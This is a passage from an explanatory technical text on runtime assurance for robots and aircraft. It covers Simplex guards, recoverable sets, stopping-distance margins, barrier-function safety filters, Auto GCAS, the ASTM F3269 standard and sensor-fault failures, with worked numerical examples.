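A robot's commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If so, the robot carries out the command, even a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it, even while the normal one is in use.

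Lecture slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compare this with majority voting on a fixed budget. They assume that the probability of a program running for time t without failing is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose that a complex program fails once in ten years on average if it gets the whole budget. The table shows what happens if the engineer divides that budget equally among several programs.

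| Design | Probability of failing within a year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs with a majority vote | 16.7% |
| One complex program and a back-up one-tenth as complex | 0.4% |

Voting does worse than a single program here because each version gets only a third of the effort. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, and the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently and that the switch between them never fails. The back-up may do much less than the main program. In the slides' example of power steering, the driver can still steer after a power failure, but steering is harder.

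### When the back-up has to take over

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the back-up can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. A robot can be within its limits but outside this set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

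For the balancing robot from earlier sections, the recoverable set is every lean below 10 degrees. The monitor can't wait until the robot reaches 10 degrees, because the main controller may push the wrong way between checks. A common rule is to multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between checks, and subtract the result from the limit. Near 10 degrees, gravity and a motor pushing the wrong way together tip the robot at 20 degrees per second. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 2 degrees and the back-up has to take over at 8 degrees.

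This calculation assumes nothing about the main controller except the motor's limit, so the same proof works whether that controller has 19 parameters or 5 billion. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller. This is a large advantage over a proof about the network itself, which pruning or retraining would invalidate.

In return, the main controller can't use leans between 8 and 10 degrees, even if it could handle them. A back-up with a small verified region therefore restricts the large controller it guards. For example, a drone guarded by a back-up certified for tilts of up to 22.5 degrees can't perform flips.

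Recovery may also be slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing designs for back-up controllers set no deadline for correcting the robot's course and don't try to make its safe region as large as possible. The balancing robot's back-up takes 0.9 seconds to bring the robot from 8 degrees to 5, but 3.9 seconds from 9.9 degrees. A second push during those 3.9 seconds could tip it over.

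The main controller must also be unable to disable its guard. Sha requires a proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller always runs on time. A separate processor makes both easier to prove, and a very small controller can run on a cheap one.

### Stopping before an obstacle

Consider a mobile robot that drives towards an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes start to work τ seconds after the monitor measures the distance, and then slow it by a metres per second every second. During the delay it travels vτ. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The back-up must therefore take over before the distance to the obstacle falls below

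d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 metres to stop. This assumes that it doesn't speed up during the delay. If the main controller could accelerate it at 1 m/s² during that time, the robot would need 0.80 metres.

Each thing the engineer is unsure of makes the stopping distance longer. If a worn brake or a heavy load might make braking 20% weaker, a is 1.6 m/s² and the robot needs 0.85 metres to stop. In a warehouse with only 0.71 metres clear, it has to drive more slowly.

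| What the engineer allows for | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Top speed with 0.71 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 0.1-second delay | 0.71 m | 1.50 m/s |
| Braking 20% weaker | 0.85 m | 1.36 m/s |
| Distance readings up to 5 cm too long | 0.76 m | 1.44 m/s |
| A delay of 0.2 seconds | 0.86 m | 1.33 m/s |
| All three | 1.05 m | 1.17 m/s |

With all three allowances, the robot loses 22% of its speed, even when the brakes are perfect and the readings exact. An engineer who can show that the brakes never weaken by more than 10% recovers some of that speed, so better measurements of the robot can help more than a better controller.

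These figures also assume that the obstacle stays still. The robot takes 0.85 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.36 metres in that time. The guard would then need 2.07 metres instead of 0.71.

### Replacing a command or correcting it

Simplex replaces the main controller's command entirely. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. It often uses a barrier function B, which falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. In each cycle, the filter looks for the command closest to the one the main controller asked for, subject to

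rate of change of B ≥ −cB

where c is a positive constant. Far from the edge, B may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose the mobile robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, 0.75 metres from the obstacle, and the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. That would leave 0.595 metres, but the robot would then be moving at 1.6 m/s and need 0.64 metres to stop. Simplex would brake at once. A filter that looked one cycle ahead would allow an acceleration of about 0.46 m/s², the largest that leaves enough room to stop, but 0.1 seconds later it would have to brake as hard as Simplex. Filters are more useful when the robot can steer, because a small turn may avoid a full stop.

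A filter can use any command the motors allow, while the recoverable set in Simplex depends on one back-up controller. A filter may therefore let the main controller operate in more states, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle.

Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering gives smoother control. According to Hobbs and colleagues, switching can make the commands chatter, or jump back and forth, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. They say filters avoid this. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a problem of filters and recommends Simplex for robots with little computing power. Both may be right about particular implementations, since a filter that updates too slowly can also overshoot and correct repeatedly.

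Keeping the back-up in control until the robot has met a stricter condition, such as standing still for a second, can remedy chattering. In the traditional Simplex design, the back-up keeps control once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add a rule for returning control to a neural network and retrain the network on its mistakes while the robot operates. They tested this on a ground rover driving through obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. The rule for returning control needs its own proof, because switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

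### Checking the future from the current state

Engineers can't always calculate a recoverable set in advance, for the same reasons that certificates are hard to find for robots with many joints. But the guard can simulate the back-up from the robot's current state. If the simulated robot stays within its limits and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still in a clear space, the current state is recoverable. This takes one simulation per cycle rather than a proof about every state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction may become less accurate the further ahead it goes.

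With such checks, even the back-up controller may not need a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check both controllers' behaviour while the system runs, without looking inside either. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the guard provably prevented collisions. Neither controller has to be small in this design, but the program that checks them still has to be correct.

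Checking takes time, and the guard has to allow for that too. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, designed a monitor that checks a learned certificate only in the region the robot could soon reach. If the robot needs h seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every ε seconds, each check must look ahead by

h + 2ε

and finish within ε seconds. The extra time keeps the robot covered until the next check is complete. For the mobile robot, which brakes for 0.75 seconds, a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds has to look 0.95 seconds ahead.

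This can save a great deal of computation. A verifier checking a robot with six state variables in advance, on a grid with 100 points along each axis, would have to examine a trillion points. A single path about as long as one axis might need only about 100. The real saving is smaller because the exact path isn't known, so the monitor has to check a region around it. Henzinger and colleagues report little overhead in a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

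### What aviation has learned

One example is Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force has fitted to some F-16s since 2014. It takes over from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

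The pilot is the unverified controller in this case, and the back-up is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance and that pilots trust it because it resembles their training.

The designers of Auto GCAS also took care to avoid unnecessary interventions. They ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that pilots would accept an intervention less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time.

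False alarms can lead people to switch a guard off. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives one false alarm in a million checks would stop a robot needlessly about every 28 hours. Waiting for two alarms in a row would make needless stops much rarer if the errors are independent. But it would add 0.1 seconds to the delay, so the mobile robot would need another 0.15 metres of room.

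Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98%. If this means that it prevents 98 of every 100 crashes it is meant to prevent, that is very good for an aircraft that already has a trained pilot. Commercial aviation, however, requires that the worst failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To meet that standard with a guard that works 98% of the time, the main controller would have to cause a dangerous situation less than once in 20 million hours, even if the two fail independently. Nobody can show by testing that a large network is that reliable. If the main controller caused one dangerous situation every 1,000 hours, the guard would have to fail in at most one of every million such situations.

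Honeywell tested a similar system on a modified Airbus A319, Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports. On three flights towards a mountain, the test pilot deliberately ignored the warnings, and the automatic recovery worked each time. This shows that the idea is practical, but three successes show with 99% confidence only that the system fails less than about 79% of the time.

### The aviation standard

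The standards organisation ASTM has turned this practice into a set of requirements, F3269, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows designers to use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that they couldn't certify in the usual way. Four other parts then have to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands:

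- an input manager, which checks the incoming data
- a safety monitor, which decides when to intervene
- one or more recovery functions, which act as back-ups
- a switch, which passes on exactly one source of commands at a time.

The designer sets the bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The space between the two is for recovery, like the balancing robot's range between 8 and 10 degrees of lean. The designer has to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

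The guarantee applies only where both the monitor and the recovery function work. Suppose a delivery robot's monitor detects any obstacle except glass, and its brakes work on any floor except ice. Its guard then doesn't cover glass doors or icy paths, and the standard would require the operator to keep the robot away from both.

ASTM also advises designers not to use a guard to make up for a badly designed main controller. The arithmetic above supports this advice because every dangerous command gives the guard another chance to fail.

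### Guards around large robot models

A guard should suit the largest robot networks best, because nobody can verify them directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex guards for controllers built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. The learned controller can output any command, but it can move the machine only while the guard permits it. The back-up controller doesn't have to do the same job, so a kitchen robot's back-up doesn't need to be able to cook.

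This is a research agenda, not a measured result. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) addresses the narrower task of following a path. It combines a reinforcement-learning controller that can adapt with a traditional controller that provides the safety guarantee. Unsafe behavior is fairly easy to define when the robot has a path to follow.

Like a formal proof, a guard needs an exact statement of what counts as harm. For a household robot, it can limit speed, force and distance from people, because sensors can measure all three. It can't easily stop the robot from putting bleach in the soup, because the arm's movements would be slow and gentle and the guard would classify every state as recoverable.

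### When the guard is wrong

The stopping rule is simple enough to check by hand, but it depends on d, the distance to the obstacle. If a camera network supplies d, the guard includes the large unverified part of the robot. ASTM requires recovery functions to use only assured data. An input manager can reject a distance of −3 metres or a sudden jump from 5 metres to 1, but it can't detect a person the camera network missed.

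The guard could use a simpler sensor instead. A soft bumper with a switch detects glass, people and furniture, but only on contact, so the robot has to stop within the thickness of the bumper. With 5 centimetres of foam, the same delay and the same brakes, its top speed is about 0.29 m/s, less than a fifth of 1.5 m/s. A laser scanner allows more speed but may miss glass. The choice of sensor determines how much of the robot's perception needs assurance and its top speed.

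If the main controller and the guard share a sensor, a single sensor fault can cause both to fail, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if the sensor reads 2 metres when the true distance is 0.5 metres, the main controller keeps driving and the guard does not intervene.

False data can also make a protective response dangerous. Cousot (2009) describes an aircraft on which a faulty sensor unit reported very high, random values for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers lowered the nose, which is the right response when that angle really is too high. The aircraft pitched down by about 8.5 degrees and lost up to 650 feet before the crew recovered it. The crew could tell something was wrong because they had other sources of information.

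The guard's model can be wrong as well. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software faults well but may not work after a physical failure, because the robot no longer moves as the design assumes. Suppose an oil spill halves the mobile robot's braking to 1 m/s². If the guard brakes 0.71 metres from the obstacle, as its proof requires, the robot still hits the obstacle at about 1.06 m/s. Even with the guard that allows for 20% weaker brakes, the robot hits it at 0.92 m/s. RSimplex is designed to handle physical and software failures together.

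Stopping may not be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its back-up can fly in circles instead. They also list two-legged walking among the published uses of run-time assurance. A robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so the back-up there has to keep it balanced, which is a much more complex task than braking.

A simple model shows how little time a walking robot has to catch itself. The model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum whose centre of mass stays one metre above the ground and moves at 1 m/s as it passes over the supporting foot. To come to rest, the robot must place its other foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance equal to its speed when the foot lands divided by 3.13 per second, the growth rate of a fall from this height. If the foot lands 0.3 seconds after the robot passes over the supporting foot, it must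 be 0.47 metres ahead. If it lands 0.1 seconds later than that, it must be 0.60 metres ahead, because the robot speeds up as it tips forward.

If the robot's legs can reach only 0.5 metres ahead, the extra tenth of a second means it can no longer stop in one step. To be sure of stopping in one step despite the delay, it must pass over its supporting foot at no more than about 0.83 m/s. A back-up that can take several steps would allow a higher speed, but it would have to control more of the robot's movement and would be harder to verify.
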